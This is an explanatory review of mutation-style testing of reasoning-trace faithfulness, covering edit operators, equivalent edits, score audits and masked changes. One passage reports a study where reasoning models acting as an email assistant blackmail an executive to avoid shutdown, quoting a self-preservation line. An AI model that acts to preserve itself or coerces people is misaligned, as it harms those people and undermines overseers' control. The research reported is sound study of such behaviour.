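Syntactic rules are thorough, but they produce many faults that no programmer would introduce. A language model can read the code and write a more plausible bug. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which mutants written by language models were much better than rule-based ones at leading testers to real faults, although more of them failed to compile and more were duplicates.

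Kiele and colleagues tested whether showing the model the existing tests helps. They gave five language models short programming problems with correct solutions, and asked for one subtle bug in each. The prompt included the existing tests in the *test-aware* condition but not in the *test-blind* condition. A mutant counted as a success if it passed the existing tests but failed at least one test in a much larger hidden suite. With the delivery function, a test-blind model might well write the wrong-sign mutant, which the existing tests kill. Because its prompt shows that the tests use only 20 and 80, a test-aware model could instead change `<` to `<=`.

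On 164 problems, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 87.8% of the time with the tests and 12.2% without them. The weakest, GPT-4.1 Mini, succeeded 31.7% and 5.5% of the time. Only 4.4% of the mutants from mutmut, a rule-based tool, met the same standard.

These percentages make the rule-based tool look worse than it was. It produced 126 successful mutants out of 2,841, while Gemini produced 144 in 164 attempts. The test-blind models also had to get past tests they could not see. When Kiele and colleagues told Gemini how its test-blind mutants had failed and allowed up to two more attempts, its success rate rose to 83.5%. Most of the advantage therefore comes from information about the tests, whether the model gets it in advance or from failed attempts.

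Test-aware generation helps find gaps in a test suite, but it is a poor way to compute a mutation score, because mutants designed to survive will lower any suite's score. Similarly, a language model given a faithfulness check could try to write unfaithful traces that pass it, and each success would expose a weakness in the check. But if the language model wrote only errors that the model being tested tends to overlook, the kill rate would be a poor measure of how the tested model treats ordinary reasoning.

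Researchers already use language models to write errors into traces. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instructed GPT-5 to imitate someone thinking aloud, make an arithmetic mistake at the earliest plausible step, and stop there without hinting that anything was wrong.

Such edits are harder to check than software mutants, because a trace can't be run the way Kiele and colleagues could run their mutants. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) instead uses a judge model to find a sentence that matters to the conclusion and, after the edit, to confirm that the trace contains the intended error and no other kind. Pairs of human reviewers then checked 120 of the edited traces for the same faults.

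### Operators for reasoning traces

Researchers have mostly chosen their operators for traces by judgement. *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* (Saffarini) uses four: a wrong calculation, a flipped logical relation, a swapped fact and a deleted step. *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses five: a wrong operation, a swapped concept, a false generalization, reordered steps and a contradiction. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026), which is about agents, defines four: flipped logic, reversed facts, negated premises and cause exchanged with effect.

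The table shows the main types of edit applied to the pens trace, along with truncation and filler from the 2023 experiments. The model sees the question and the edited text, then writes the rest, except after truncation or filler, when it must answer immediately. The third column gives the follower's answer.

| Operator | Pens trace after the edit | Follower's answer | What the edit can reveal |
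|---|---|---|---|
| Change a number | 4 x 6 = 26; | 21 | Whether the model carries a wrong result forward |
| Flip a logical relation | 4 x 6 = 24; returns add to sales, so 24 + 5 = 29; | 29 | Whether it accepts a wrong plan with correct arithmetic |
| Swap a fact | There were 3 boxes of 6; 3 x 6 = 18; | 13 | Whether it takes facts from the trace or from the question |
| Delete a step | 24 - 5 = 19; | 19 | Whether it needs the missing step in writing |
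| Truncate | 4 x 6 = 24; | 24 | Whether it can finish without the remaining steps |
| Reorder | 24 - 5 = 19; 4 x 6 = 24; | 24, if it takes the last result | Whether the order of the steps matters |
| Insert a contradiction | 4 x 6 = 24; the boxes held 20 pens in all; | 15 or 19 | Which of two conflicting statements it uses |
| Replace with filler | A row of dots | None | Whether extra length helps without any content |

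Edits that change a number, a relation or a fact are the easiest to interpret because each implies one specific new answer. A contradiction implies two answers, one of which is the original. Deleting only the first step doesn't remove the information, because the next step still contains the 24, so even a model that relies on its reasoning will answer 19. The experimenter would have to delete every later mention of the 24 as well.

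Saffarini tested 11 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 30 problems, applying all four corruptions to each problem, for a total of 1,320 trials. In each trial the model had to give two answers, one that followed the corrupted reasoning and one worked out from scratch. For a pens trace with "4 x 6 = 26", these would be 21 and 19. The first answer shows whether the model can follow the edited trace, which helps rule out the possibility that it misread the edit.

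Saffarini calls reasoning *decorative* if the model's answer stays the same after an error is inserted, even though the model can repeat the corrupted reasoning on request. This definition also covers a model that silently recalculates each step. About a fifth of trials were decorative and the rest were not all faithful. Faithful trials made up 56.1% of the total, with the newest large models scoring 67% to 69% and the smallest 35% to 42%. When asked whether a corrupted trace contained an error, the models said so only 4.1% of the time, even with a hint. This suggests that few of them were deliberately correcting errors, but it does not rule out silent recalculation.

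An early version of that detection test labelled the parts of each trace "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and the apparent detection rate rose above 95%. Saffarini concluded that the labels had reduced the task to spotting a piece of text, and recommended using the model's own multi-paragraph reasoning. The format of an edited trace can therefore affect the result more than the error in it does.

Sun and colleagues measure whether a model prefers a trace's original continuation to a flawed one, rather than whether its answer changes. They split the trace at some point and have a model use one of their five operators to write a flawed continuation of the first part. The *intra-chain faithfulness* score is the share of comparisons in which the model prefers the original. The three-step pens trace can be split in two places, and five operators at each give ten comparisons, so preferring the original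 in eight would score 0.8. They multiply this by a second score, the model's confidence that the trace leads to the correct answer. If that were 0.9, the combined score would be 0.72.

Choosing among sampled traces by this total raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems to 86.6%, from 78.7% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The total is therefore useful for picking good solutions, but it is weaker evidence that a trace is faithful to how the model reached its answer. A flawed continuation often ends in a wrong answer, and the model may prefer the original for that reason alone.

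*Project Ariadne* describes four operators, but Khanzadeh tested only one, a logic flip at the first step, using an agent based on GPT-4o. The final answer stayed nearly the same in 96% of science cases and 92% of general knowledge cases, but in only 20% of mathematics cases. In one example, an agent forced to start from the premise that humans are not warming the climate still reached its original conclusion. Khanzadeh takes this as proof that the reasoning plays no part in factual answers, but observes that the agent often detected the contradiction and corrected it in later steps.

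The figures are uncertain. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 queries but reports results for 30 traces. A rate that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 traces, and one that rounds to 92% requires at least 12, so the percentages cannot all be shares of those 30.

Other researchers measure a different outcome after the edit. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* calls its edits "counterfactual mutations" and tests whether they make the final answer less likely to be supported by a fixed body of evidence. This measure suits agents that look things up, because an agent can keep its answer while losing the support for it, or change its answer to one that the evidence supports equally well.

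Where researchers do report results by operator, the differences are large. *C2-Faith* either rewrites a single step to make it illogical or deletes between 10% and 70% of the middle steps. On 450 solutions, the most discriminating judge, o4-mini, flagged 92.0% of the rewritten steps and 10.4% of the originals. But even when 70% of the middle steps were deleted, the judges rated the completeness of the reasoning at about 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. The two tasks use different scales, but the results suggest that judges notice a bad step much more readily than a missing one. The steps were deleted at random, so some of them may have been unnecessary.

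In the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, checking only the final answers would have missed most of the difference between operators. Models recovered about equally well from a wrong step and from an unrelated Wikipedia passage. But halfway through a trace, the wrong step lengthened the reasoning by 63% on average, and the Wikipedia passage lengthened it by 226%. One model with very long recoveries inflates both averages, but the Wikipedia passage lengthened the reasoning more than the wrong step did in all nine models.

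### Freezing, regenerating or carrying the error through

After changing "4 x 6 = 24" to "4 x 6 = 26", the experimenter must decide what to do with the rest of the trace. They can leave it unchanged, let the model regenerate it, or carry the error through by hand so that the trace is consistent and ends in the wrong answer. The prompt in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) asks for the third kind of edit. In its example, a shopper's two oranges at $3 each come to $5 instead of $6, and the total falls from $14 to $13 to match.

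The next table shows how the four idealised readers would respond to the same wrong product under each arrangement.

| Rest of the trace | What the model is given | Follower | Copier | Ignorer | Corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 4 x 6 = 26; 24 - 5 = 19; the answer is 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Carried through | 4 x 6 = 26; 26 - 5 = 21; the answer is 21 | 21 | 21 | 19 | 19 |
| Regenerated | 4 x 6 = 26; | 21 | No answer to copy | 19 | 19 |

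If an early step is edited and the rest are frozen, the model will answer 19 however it reads the reasoning, because the later steps still contain the correct values. The unchanged answer therefore doesn't show how the model reads. Freezing works better when the edit comes at the end of the calculation. Given "4 x 6 = 24; 24 - 5 = 17; the answer is 19", a model that follows the calculation would answer 17, while one that copies the stated answer would answer 19.

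*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) uses frozen edits in this way to test judge models. One edit replaces only the final answer with a wrong number. Another puts the same wrong number wherever the correct one appears, which in the pens trace would give "24 - 5 = 17; the answer is 17". If a judge accepts the second version more often than the first, it is rewarding consistency, since both give the same wrong answer. A third edit deletes the last quarter of the reasoning and puts the correct answer back at the end, so if a judge rejects this version, its verdict must depend on the reasoning.

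Regeneration tests whether an error influences what the model writes next. It is closer to how a model normally works, but it lets the model correct the error in writing and return to 19. The unchanged answer may then depend entirely on the new text. If the model is instead given a frozen or carried-through trace and asked for an immediate answer, it can't correct the error in writing. The same model could therefore seem to ignore its reasoning in one experiment and follow it in another. For example, a model that checks its work as it writes would recover from "4 x 6 = 26" if it could continue, but might accept a finished calculation that ends in 21.

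### Text the model would not have written

A model reads an edited step in the context of everything before it, including the style. In one test by von Recum and colleagues, another model wrote one correct step in the solution to a problem about a two-digit number. The original model responded with "Wait", checked the step, found it correct and carried on. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences express doubt. That share rose after every kind of edit except rewording, which lowered it, and it returned to normal within about five sentences.

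This reaction can distort a result in either direction. Barez and colleagues warned that unfamiliar text may change the answer whether or not the step mattered. But the model may also treat an odd sentence as unreliable and ignore it, which makes the step look less important than it was. Deletion can have the same effects, since a trace that begins "24 - 5 = 19" uses an unexplained number. Hand-written errors are especially likely to cause this problem, because a strong model almost never writes an error like "4 x 6 = 26".

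In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and *off-policy* if not. They make on-policy edits by *resampling*, which means cutting the trace just before a step and letting the model write a new step and everything after it. They repeat this many times to compare the answers that follow different versions of the step.

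The new step often means the same thing as the old one. If the model resamples "4 x 6 = 24", it will probably write "that makes 24 pens", and the answer will stay the same whether or not it depends on the product. *Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier study of resampling, calls such steps *overdetermined*. It found that calculations are usually replaced by other calculations, while plans and recalled facts are more often replaced by something else. It therefore keeps only replacements that differ in meaning from the original, as do Macar and colleagues.

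They measure the importance of a step by comparing the answers that follow the original step with those that follow a different one. Let *p*(*a*) be the share of continuations that give answer *a* with the original step, and *q*(*a*) the share with a different step. Then, adding over all the answers:

importance = Σ *q*(*a*) ln(*q*(*a*) / *p*(*a*))

This quantity, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is 0 if the shares are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose the pens model answers 19 in 90% of continuations and 21 in 10% with the original step, and the shares are 60% and 40% with a different step. The importance is then 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

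The idea behind a deleted step can also return later in the trace. Macar and colleagues therefore resample again whenever it does, and define the step's *resilience* as the number of rounds needed to keep the idea out. They applied this to a scenario in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They used 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models.

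When Macar and colleagues replaced a sentence only once, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When they kept its content out of the whole trace, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as more important. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four rounds of replacement, and removing them made almost no difference, with an importance of 0.001 to 0.003. They conclude only that these sentences did little to produce the blackmail, not that the models have no drive to preserve themselves.

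They also compared on-policy and off-policy edits by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's other traces had almost no effect on average. Sentences the model produced by resampling at the point of insertion had much larger effects, and some types eliminated the blackmail. This suggests that studies with hand-written edits can underestimate how much a model's decisions depend on its reasoning.

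Naturalness may not explain the whole difference between resampled and hand-written sentences. The experimenters selected resampled sentences for the intended meaning, but a resampled sentence of doubt could also contain a new plan, such as writing to a different colleague, which a generic hand-written sentence would not. The two kinds of sentence also differed less in their immediate effects than in their final ones. In the blackmail scenario, hand-written sentences shifted the model's plan in the next few lines 64.7% of the time, and resampled ones 67.4%.

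Resampling also limits which errors a researcher can test. Like the competent programmer hypothesis, it restricts the mutants to realistic ones, in this case traces the model might have written. For a question as easy as the pens one, nearly all of those traces are correct, so resampling would hardly ever produce "4 x 6 = 26". It can show which of the model's plausible alternatives lead to different answers, but a researcher who wants to know how the model handles an unusual error still has to plant one. Resampling also takes a lot of compute, with 100 continuations for every sentence in the blackmail experiments.

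Any single-step edit can miss an influence spread over the whole trace. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint had swayed a model. For each question, they chose a trace that never mentioned the hint and copied it one sentence at a time into a prompt without the hint. The hinted answer usually became gradually more likely as they added sentences, with no single sentence responsible. Replacing one sentence in such a trace might change very little, even though the whole trace determines the answer.

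### Comparing operators against random edits

Another response to odd text is to accept that every edit does some damage and measure how much a random edit of the same size would do. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) develops this method mainly for explanations that mark the most important words in an input. It keeps the marked words, removes or replaces the rest, and measures how much of the model's original prediction remains. It then repeats the test with 50 random sets of words of equal size. The *win rate* is the share of random sets that preserve less of the prediction than the marked words do.

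They use two operators. Deletion removes the words that the explanation leaves unmarked, and *retrieval infill* replaces them with words from other examples, so that the text keeps its length. In one example, a model is 78% confident that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is a positive review, and 50% confident when given no text. The explanation marks "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers confidence to 72%, so the explanation preserves (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal, and its win rate is 92%. When the other words are replaced instead, it preserves 39% of the signal and its win rate is 68%.

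In the main experiments, the choice of operator sometimes reversed the conclusion. When Llama 3.2 was judging whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill, worse than chance. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, both operators gave about 77%. Changing the operator moved 5 of 28 such results across the threshold for positive evidence. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two operators and treating any gap between them as uncertainty about the result.

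Random baselines also matter for reasoning steps. Basu and Chakraborty compared their method with an older measure that has no baseline, in 120 combinations of model, task and metric. When the two disagreed about whether the marked steps were necessary, the older measure's result was the more favourable one in 92% of cases. In one case it scored the steps at 0.95 out of 1, but removing them only did more damage than removing random steps 19% of the time. Most of their apparent importance came from the effect of removing any steps at all.

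The equivalent test for the pens trace would compare the effect of deleting "4 x 6 = 24" with that of deleting other steps of similar length. The pens trace has only three steps, so there is little to compare, but long traces from reasoning models have many. The comparison is fair only if the random edits disrupt the text about as much as the deliberate one. Cutting a remark like "let me think about this" leaves a smooth text, while cutting a calculation leaves a gap, so a model that reacts only to gaps could still seem to depend on the calculation.

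Basu and Chakraborty's results for reasoning steps are preliminary, and both of their step-level operators remove text. On 50 school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.13 for necessity when they removed individual words and 0.80 when they removed whole steps. The size of the piece removed can therefore affect whether a model seems to depend on its reasoning.

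## Edits that should leave the answer unchanged

Any set of mutation operators will produce some edits that don't change the correct answer. If the model keeps its answer after such an edit, that is no evidence that it ignored its reasoning. Software engineers have the same problem with equivalent mutants, and have spent decades looking for ways to remove them from the mutation score.

### Why no procedure can find them all

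Whether a mutant is equivalent, meaning that it behaves the same as the original program, often depends on the surrounding code. One of the student-written mutants that Straubinger and colleagues collected changes `a > b` to `a >= b` in a function that returns the larger of two numbers. The two versions differ only when the numbers are equal, and then returning either one gives the same result. In the delivery function, the same operator changed `<` to `<=` and produced a real fault.

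Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues (2018), in *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants*, cite Budd and Angluin (1982), in *Two notions of correctness and their relation to testing*, for the result that automatic identification is not always possible. To see why, suppose that some procedure could always tell whether a mutant is equivalent, and apply it to this program:

```
def total(price):
    mystery()
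    return price + 5
```

Here `mystery` stands for any piece of code. The mutant returns `price + 6` instead. If `mystery` finishes, the two versions return different totals, so the mutant is not equivalent. If `mystery` runs forever, neither version returns anything, so the mutant is equivalent. The procedure would therefore determine whether any piece of code finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

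The proof rules out any method that is right about every program, but not methods that decide many cases and leave the rest to people.

### Inspection by hand

Schuler and Zeller (2012), in *Covering and Uncovering Equivalent Mutants*, took 20 surviving mutants at random from each of seven open-source Java programs and checked all 140 by hand. To show that a mutant was not equivalent, they wrote a test that killed it. They found 63 of the mutants (45%) were equivalent. Each decision took 14 minutes and 28 seconds on average, and the slowest took 130 minutes.

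The 45% is a share of surviving mutants. Schuler and Zeller put equivalent mutants at about 7% of all mutants, including killed ones. Better tests kill more of the non-equivalent mutants, while the number of equivalent ones stays the same. The equivalent share of survivors therefore rises as tests improve, and would reach 100% with a perfect set of tests.

The later study of student-written mutants fits this pattern. Straubinger and colleagues ran 11,261 tests, collected over five years of a testing game, on 18,223 mutants and killed 91% of them. They used automatic tools to find some equivalent mutants among the 1,628 survivors, then classified 268 of the rest by hand. From this they estimate that 5.75% of all the mutants were equivalent, which is about 64% of the survivors.

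People also make mistakes when they judge equivalence. In the game, a player whose mutant was suspected of being equivalent could try to write a test that killed it or concede that it was equivalent. Of the 1,000 mutants that players conceded, 658 were not equivalent. Careful inspectors would probably do better, since some players may have conceded just to get on with the game, as Straubinger and colleagues acknowledge. Papadakis, Jia and colleagues, in *Trivial Compiler Equivalence*, cite a 1980 experiment in which testers classified about 80% of mutants correctly.

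### Compilers and language models as detectors

Papadakis and colleagues propose an automatic check that takes little computation. The tester compiles the original program and the mutant, then compares the machine code. If the two are identical, the mutant is certainly equivalent and the tester can discard it. If they differ, the mutant may still be equivalent. The method found about 30% of the known equivalent mutants in a set of 18 hand-analysed programs. On the student-written mutants it found 16.7%, and a version that first optimises the compiled code found 41.5%.

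Language models can find more equivalent mutants, but their judgements are not certain. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, compared 13 families of models on 3,302 pairs of original and mutant in Java and 1,088 in C. They measured accuracy with the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of flagged mutants that are really equivalent) with recall (the share of equivalent mutants that the model flags), and averaged it over the equivalent and non-equivalent classes. After training on half of the pairs, the best models, both specialised for code, scored 86.58% in Java and 91.57% in C on the other half. A 2023 version of GPT-4, given only written instructions, scored 53.61% and 19.41%.

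Most of the C mutants were equivalent, so a model that answered "equivalent" every time would have scored about 45%, well above GPT-4. Shu and colleagues split the pairs at random, and the test mutants came from the same few dozen programs as the training mutants. This gave the trained models some advantage, and their accuracy on an unfamiliar program could be lower. The compiler check scored at best 50.80% in Java and 10.08% in C, but these figures understate its value because Shu and colleagues counted every pair that failed to compile as an error.

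### Equivalent edits to a trace

Because a trace deals with one question, while a program has to work for every input, an edit to a trace is equivalent if the follower, one of the four idealised readers, would still reach the same answer to that question from the edited trace. This definition adapts the one used for software, and the studies that edit traces don't use it.

Turing's result is no longer the obstacle when there is only one question to consider. For a trace like the one about pens, the experimenter can redo the sum. Steps in ordinary language are harder to check because people can disagree about what follows from them.

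Some edits are equivalent because they don't change the meaning. For example, "4 x 6 = 24" can be replaced with "6 x 4 = 24" or "four boxes hold 24 pens".

Other edits introduce an error into a step that the conclusion does not need. Lanham and colleagues print a trace that compares light and sound. Its steps include the claims that only light can cross a vacuum and that light travels much faster, and its conclusion is that the two are alike only in being waves. An edit that made sound faster than light would add a serious error, but light and sound would still both be waves, so a model that keeps its answer may still have taken the whole trace into account.

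An edit that introduces a real error can also leave the answer unchanged if the question is coarse. If the question asks whether more than 10 pens were sold, changing the product from 24 to 26 raises the result from 19 to 21, but the answer is still yes. It would change only if the product fell to 15 or less. The same can happen with multiple-choice questions if the wrong result is still closest to the original option.

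An experimenter can keep the rewordings as a control, but should leave errors in unneeded steps out of the score. When an error doesn't change the answer to the question, asking for the number of pens instead may make the edit usable, since a model that follows the edited reasoning would then say 21. Edits that survive because the model corrected the error or reached the answer another way must stay in the score. They are not equivalent, because they would have changed the answer of a model that followed the edited reasoning.

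### Planted mistakes that change nothing

Lanham and colleagues estimated that at least 80% of their planted mistakes were plausible. They generated the mistakes with a model that had not been trained as an assistant. Its prompt contained three examples of a sentence with a mistake added, followed by the sentence to alter, and it could write up to 30 tokens, or word fragments.

One of those examples is nearly an equivalent edit. Marla runs 32 laps an hour, Nick walks 12, and the question asks how long Marla needs to complete 5 more laps than Nick. She gains 20 laps an hour, so the answer is 15 minutes. The mistaken version gives their speeds as 30 and 10 and the gain as 15, which makes the answer 20 minutes. If it had changed only the two speeds, the gain would still have been 20 and the answer still 15 minutes.

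Lanham and colleagues don't describe the remaining edits, which could be up to a fifth of the total. Some may have been rewordings or true statements. These would lower the score, because each would count as a mistake that didn't change the model's answer. Others may have been garbled or absurd. Those could raise the score if they changed the answer, or lower it if they didn't.

If a fifth of the edits were equivalent and none of those changed an answer, dividing by 0.8 would correct the results. The area over the curve for adding mistakes would rise from 0.52 to 0.65 on AQuA, the algebra problems, and from 0.07 to about 0.09 on ARC Easy, the easier science questions, so the gap between the tasks would remain. For equivalent edits to explain the whole gap, about 87% of the edits on ARC Easy would have to be equivalent, even if none were on AQuA.

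However, more than a fifth of the edits could be equivalent despite the 80% figure, because a plausible mistake, such as the claim that sound travels faster than light, can itself be equivalent. Traces for science questions may contain many facts that the conclusion doesn't need, while in algebra most steps feed into the next one. Some of the difference between the tasks could therefore reflect how many of the planted mistakes mattered, and only an audit of the edits could show how much.

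### Correcting a score with an audit

Suppose a researcher makes 200 edits and 90 of them change the answer. The raw score is 90/200, or 0.45. The researcher then inspects 50 of the 110 survivors, chosen at random, and finds that 18 are equivalent. If the same share, 36%, holds for all the survivors, about 40 of them are equivalent, and the corrected score is:

90 / (200 − 0.36 × 110) = 90 / 160.4 ≈ 0.56

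With a sample of 50, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of equivalent survivors runs from about 24% to 50%, which puts the score between about 0.52 and 0.62. Because the audit covered almost half of the survivors, a corrected interval narrows the score's range to about 0.53 to 0.60.

The correction assumes that none of the 90 edits that changed the answer was equivalent. In software this is true by definition, so Straubinger and colleagues had to examine only the survivors. But a language model may change its answer after a harmless rewording. If 10 of the 90 edits were equivalent, subtracting them from the numerator and denominator would leave 80/150.4, or 0.53.

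An audit should therefore include some of the edits that changed the answer, preferably mixed in with the survivors. It also helps to hide the results from the auditor, who might otherwise explain a survivor by calling the edit harmless. Such mistakes inflate the score. If 6 of the 18 edits judged equivalent were real errors, the corrected score would be 0.52 instead of 0.56.

### Harmless edits as a control

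Equivalent edits are a nuisance when they occur by accident, but researchers can make them on purpose to measure false alarms. A rewording that keeps the meaning should not change the model's answer. If the answer does change, the model either reacted to something other than the meaning or would have answered differently on a second run even without the edit. Rewordings like those in the 2023 paraphrasing test can therefore also serve as a control for planted mistakes.

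The false-alarm rate also lets us relax the assumption behind the audit. Suppose that 10% of deliberate rewordings change the answer, and that accidental equivalent edits do so at the same rate. The roughly 40 equivalent survivors are then 90% of about 44 equivalent edits, and the other 4 are among the 90 edits that changed the answer. Removing these 4 gives a score of 0.55.

Without harmless edits as a control, an unstable model can appear to depend heavily on its reasoning. Suppose one model changes its answer after 80% of edits that introduce an error and 75% of harmless edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, while another does so after 60% and 5%. The first model has the higher mutation score, but it changes its answer almost as often after harmless edits as after harmful ones. The second model's changed answers are much better evidence that the content of its reasoning matters.

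### Two kinds of edit in a medical audit

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, built this control into a test of medical reasoning. They tested 14 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions from each of four collections. Of their 30 types of edit, 17 alter the trace and 13 alter the question, though three commercial models received only 13 types in total. The model continues from the altered text after an edit to the trace, but starts again after an edit to the question.

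Xu and colleagues label an edit *destructive* if it changes something a faithful trace should react to, and *preserving* if it leaves the clinical content intact. Destructive edits include deleting a step, changing a number, turning "reports" into "does not report" and swapping "acute" for "chronic". Preserving edits include synonyms and irrelevant additions to the question, such as a note that the patient's cousin recently travelled abroad.

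Let *D* be the share of destructive edits after which the answer changes, and *P* the share of preserving edits after which it changes. Xu and colleagues define a *faithfulness composite score*:

score = 0.5 × *D* + 0.5 × (1 − *P*)

This is the same as 0.5 + 0.5 × (*D* − *P*), so the score depends only on the difference between the two rates. A model that changes its answer after every destructive edit and no preserving one scores 1. A model that never changes its answer scores 0.5, and so does a model that changes it after every edit. The model that always changes its answer would have a perfect mutation score on the destructive edits alone, but its changed answers can't be used to tell what an edit did to the evidence. In the imaginary comparison above, the unstable model scores about 0.53 and the steadier one about 0.78.

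All 14 models had average composite scores between 0.50 and 0.54. The composite hides large differences between them, because a model can reach 0.5 by reacting to almost nothing or to almost everything. Xu and colleagues call these patterns *inert* and *omnivorous*. Gemma-2-9B, a general model, scored 0.52 and changed its answer after 6% of destructive edits, while Meditron-7B, a medical model, scored 0.50 and changed its answer after 44%. It is therefore better to report *D* and *P* alongside the composite.

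The table shows how often three of the models changed their answers after selected edits.

| Edit | Label | Gemma-2-9B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Meditron-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a number in the trace | Destructive | 3 | 15 | 41 |
| Add a neutral sentence to the trace | Preserving | 3 | 16 | 40 |
| Use synonyms in the trace | Preserving | 3 | 18 | 67 |
| Reverse the severity in the question | Destructive | 11 | 13 | 56 |
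| Add an irrelevant sentence to the question | Preserving | 17 | 26 | 72 |
| Remove a sentence from the question | Destructive | 33 | 41 | 72 |

Changing a number in the trace had about the same effect as adding a neutral sentence. Adding something irrelevant to the question changed all three models' answers more often than reversing severity did. These models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling does not explain the changes.

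Some of the destructive edits may have been equivalent. The rule for changing numbers can change any number in the trace, so where a model labels its steps, the rule could turn "Step 2" into "Step 3" and leave the reasoning intact.

Xu and colleagues asked two clinicians to review 197 examples of edited questions, about a quarter of which had only an irrelevant sentence added. The clinicians' reviews left the original answer defensible in 98.5% of the examples, including some that one or both of them found ambiguous. In 60.4%, both agreed that the answer had not shifted at all. Even so, most of the destructive edits to the questions appear to leave the answer unchanged. A careful reader would usually keep the original answer on those edits and so score about 0.5, the same as a model that ignored them.

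Xu and colleagues therefore prefer the *chain-decoupling rate*, the share of destructive question edits after which the answer stays the same and the new trace doesn't mention the changed detail. In one example, they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about preventing mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still discussed the acute form and chose the same drug. Across the 11 models whose traces they had stored, the rate for changes to age, sex, severity and negation was 72.9% when they checked the traces with a rule that looked for particular words, and 74.3% when a language model judged whether the traces had used the new detail.

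This measure avoids penalising a model for keeping a correct answer, but it tests whether the trace reflects the edit, and the answer could still be independent of a trace that does. It also counts a trace as failing when it omits an irrelevant detail. If an edit changes a patient from a man to a woman in a question about which nerve an injury has damaged, a sound trace may not need to mention the patient's sex. Checking how often the original traces mentioned the original details would help to distinguish such omissions from failures to read the question.

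## Edits that matter but leave no mark on the answer

An edit can also survive when it damages a step the model would normally use. The model may correct the error, work out the answer another way, or find the same information elsewhere in the trace. Such an edit is a *masked change*, one that matters but leaves the output the same. In the mutation score, it counts the same as an edit to a step the model never used.

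### How a fault becomes visible

Software engineers know this problem well, because faulty programs often give the right output. Voas (1992), in *PIE*, divided the path from a fault to a visible failure into stages and estimated a probability for each. Ammann and Offutt added a final stage in their textbook *Introduction to Software Testing*. Take a mutant of the delivery function that charges a fee of 6 instead of 5. For a test to kill it, four things must happen:

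1. The test must *reach* the changed code. A test of some other function never runs it.
2. The change must *corrupt* the program's state, meaning the values it holds at that moment. An order of 80 runs the changed line, but the fee is 0 either way.
3. The corrupted value must *spread* to the output. If the function rounded totals to the nearest 10, an order of 21 would come to 26 in the original and 27 in the mutant, and both would round to 30.
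4. The test must *observe* the difference. A test that checks only whether `total(20)` is more than 20 passes whether the result is 25 or 26.

By analogy, the same stages apply to a model that reads "4 x 6 = 26" in the pens trace and continues. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each is conditional on the success of the earlier stages.

| Stage | What must happen | How the edit can fail here | Probability |
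|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | The model draws on the edited step | It answers from the question alone | 0.95 |
| Corrupt | The model takes the product to be 26 | It silently works out 24 | 0.8 |
| Spread | The 26 carries through to the answer | It corrects the error later, or uses a 24 from another step | 0.5 |
| Observe | The scoring rule records the new answer | The model writes "21, not 19", and the rule takes the last number | 0.9 |

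Multiplying the four gives 0.95 x 0.8 x 0.5 x 0.9, or about 0.34. The answer changes after only about a third of the edits, although the model draws on 95% of the edited steps. A model that drew on only 34% of them would get the same score if its answer changed after each of those edits. To find out why a score is low, a researcher has to measure the stages separately or change one at a time. In this example, preventing every later repair would raise the score to 0.68, while a perfect scoring rule would raise it only to 0.38.

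### Correction, written out or silent

Reasoning models often do not carry planted errors forward. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, sums of two three-digit numbers. They prepared 256 traces in the model's usual style, which adds the hundreds, tens and units in turn, and changed a digit in one step. The next number the model wrote followed from the changed digit 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered version about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

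They then let the model continue freely and sorted 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73.3% of them, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In 13.3%, it reasoned with the error but still gave the correct answer, and in 10%, it added a strange extra step that made the error harmless. For example, when a trace for 252 + 175 added 500, the model subtracted 325 to get the correct answer. It followed the error to a wrong answer in only 3.3%. A mutation score based on final answers would therefore be about 0.03, even though the model openly reacted to the error most of the time.

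Kang and colleagues don't take the written corrections as proof that the model was using its trace. The model may already have had the right total and written the correction to get back to it.

How often a planted error leads to a wrong answer depends partly on how hard the task is for the model. The table covers traces that originally led to correct answers and shows how often the models Jia and Mu tested answered incorrectly after a step was altered.

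| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K, %) | Exam questions (MMLU, %) | Hard reasoning tasks (BBH, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

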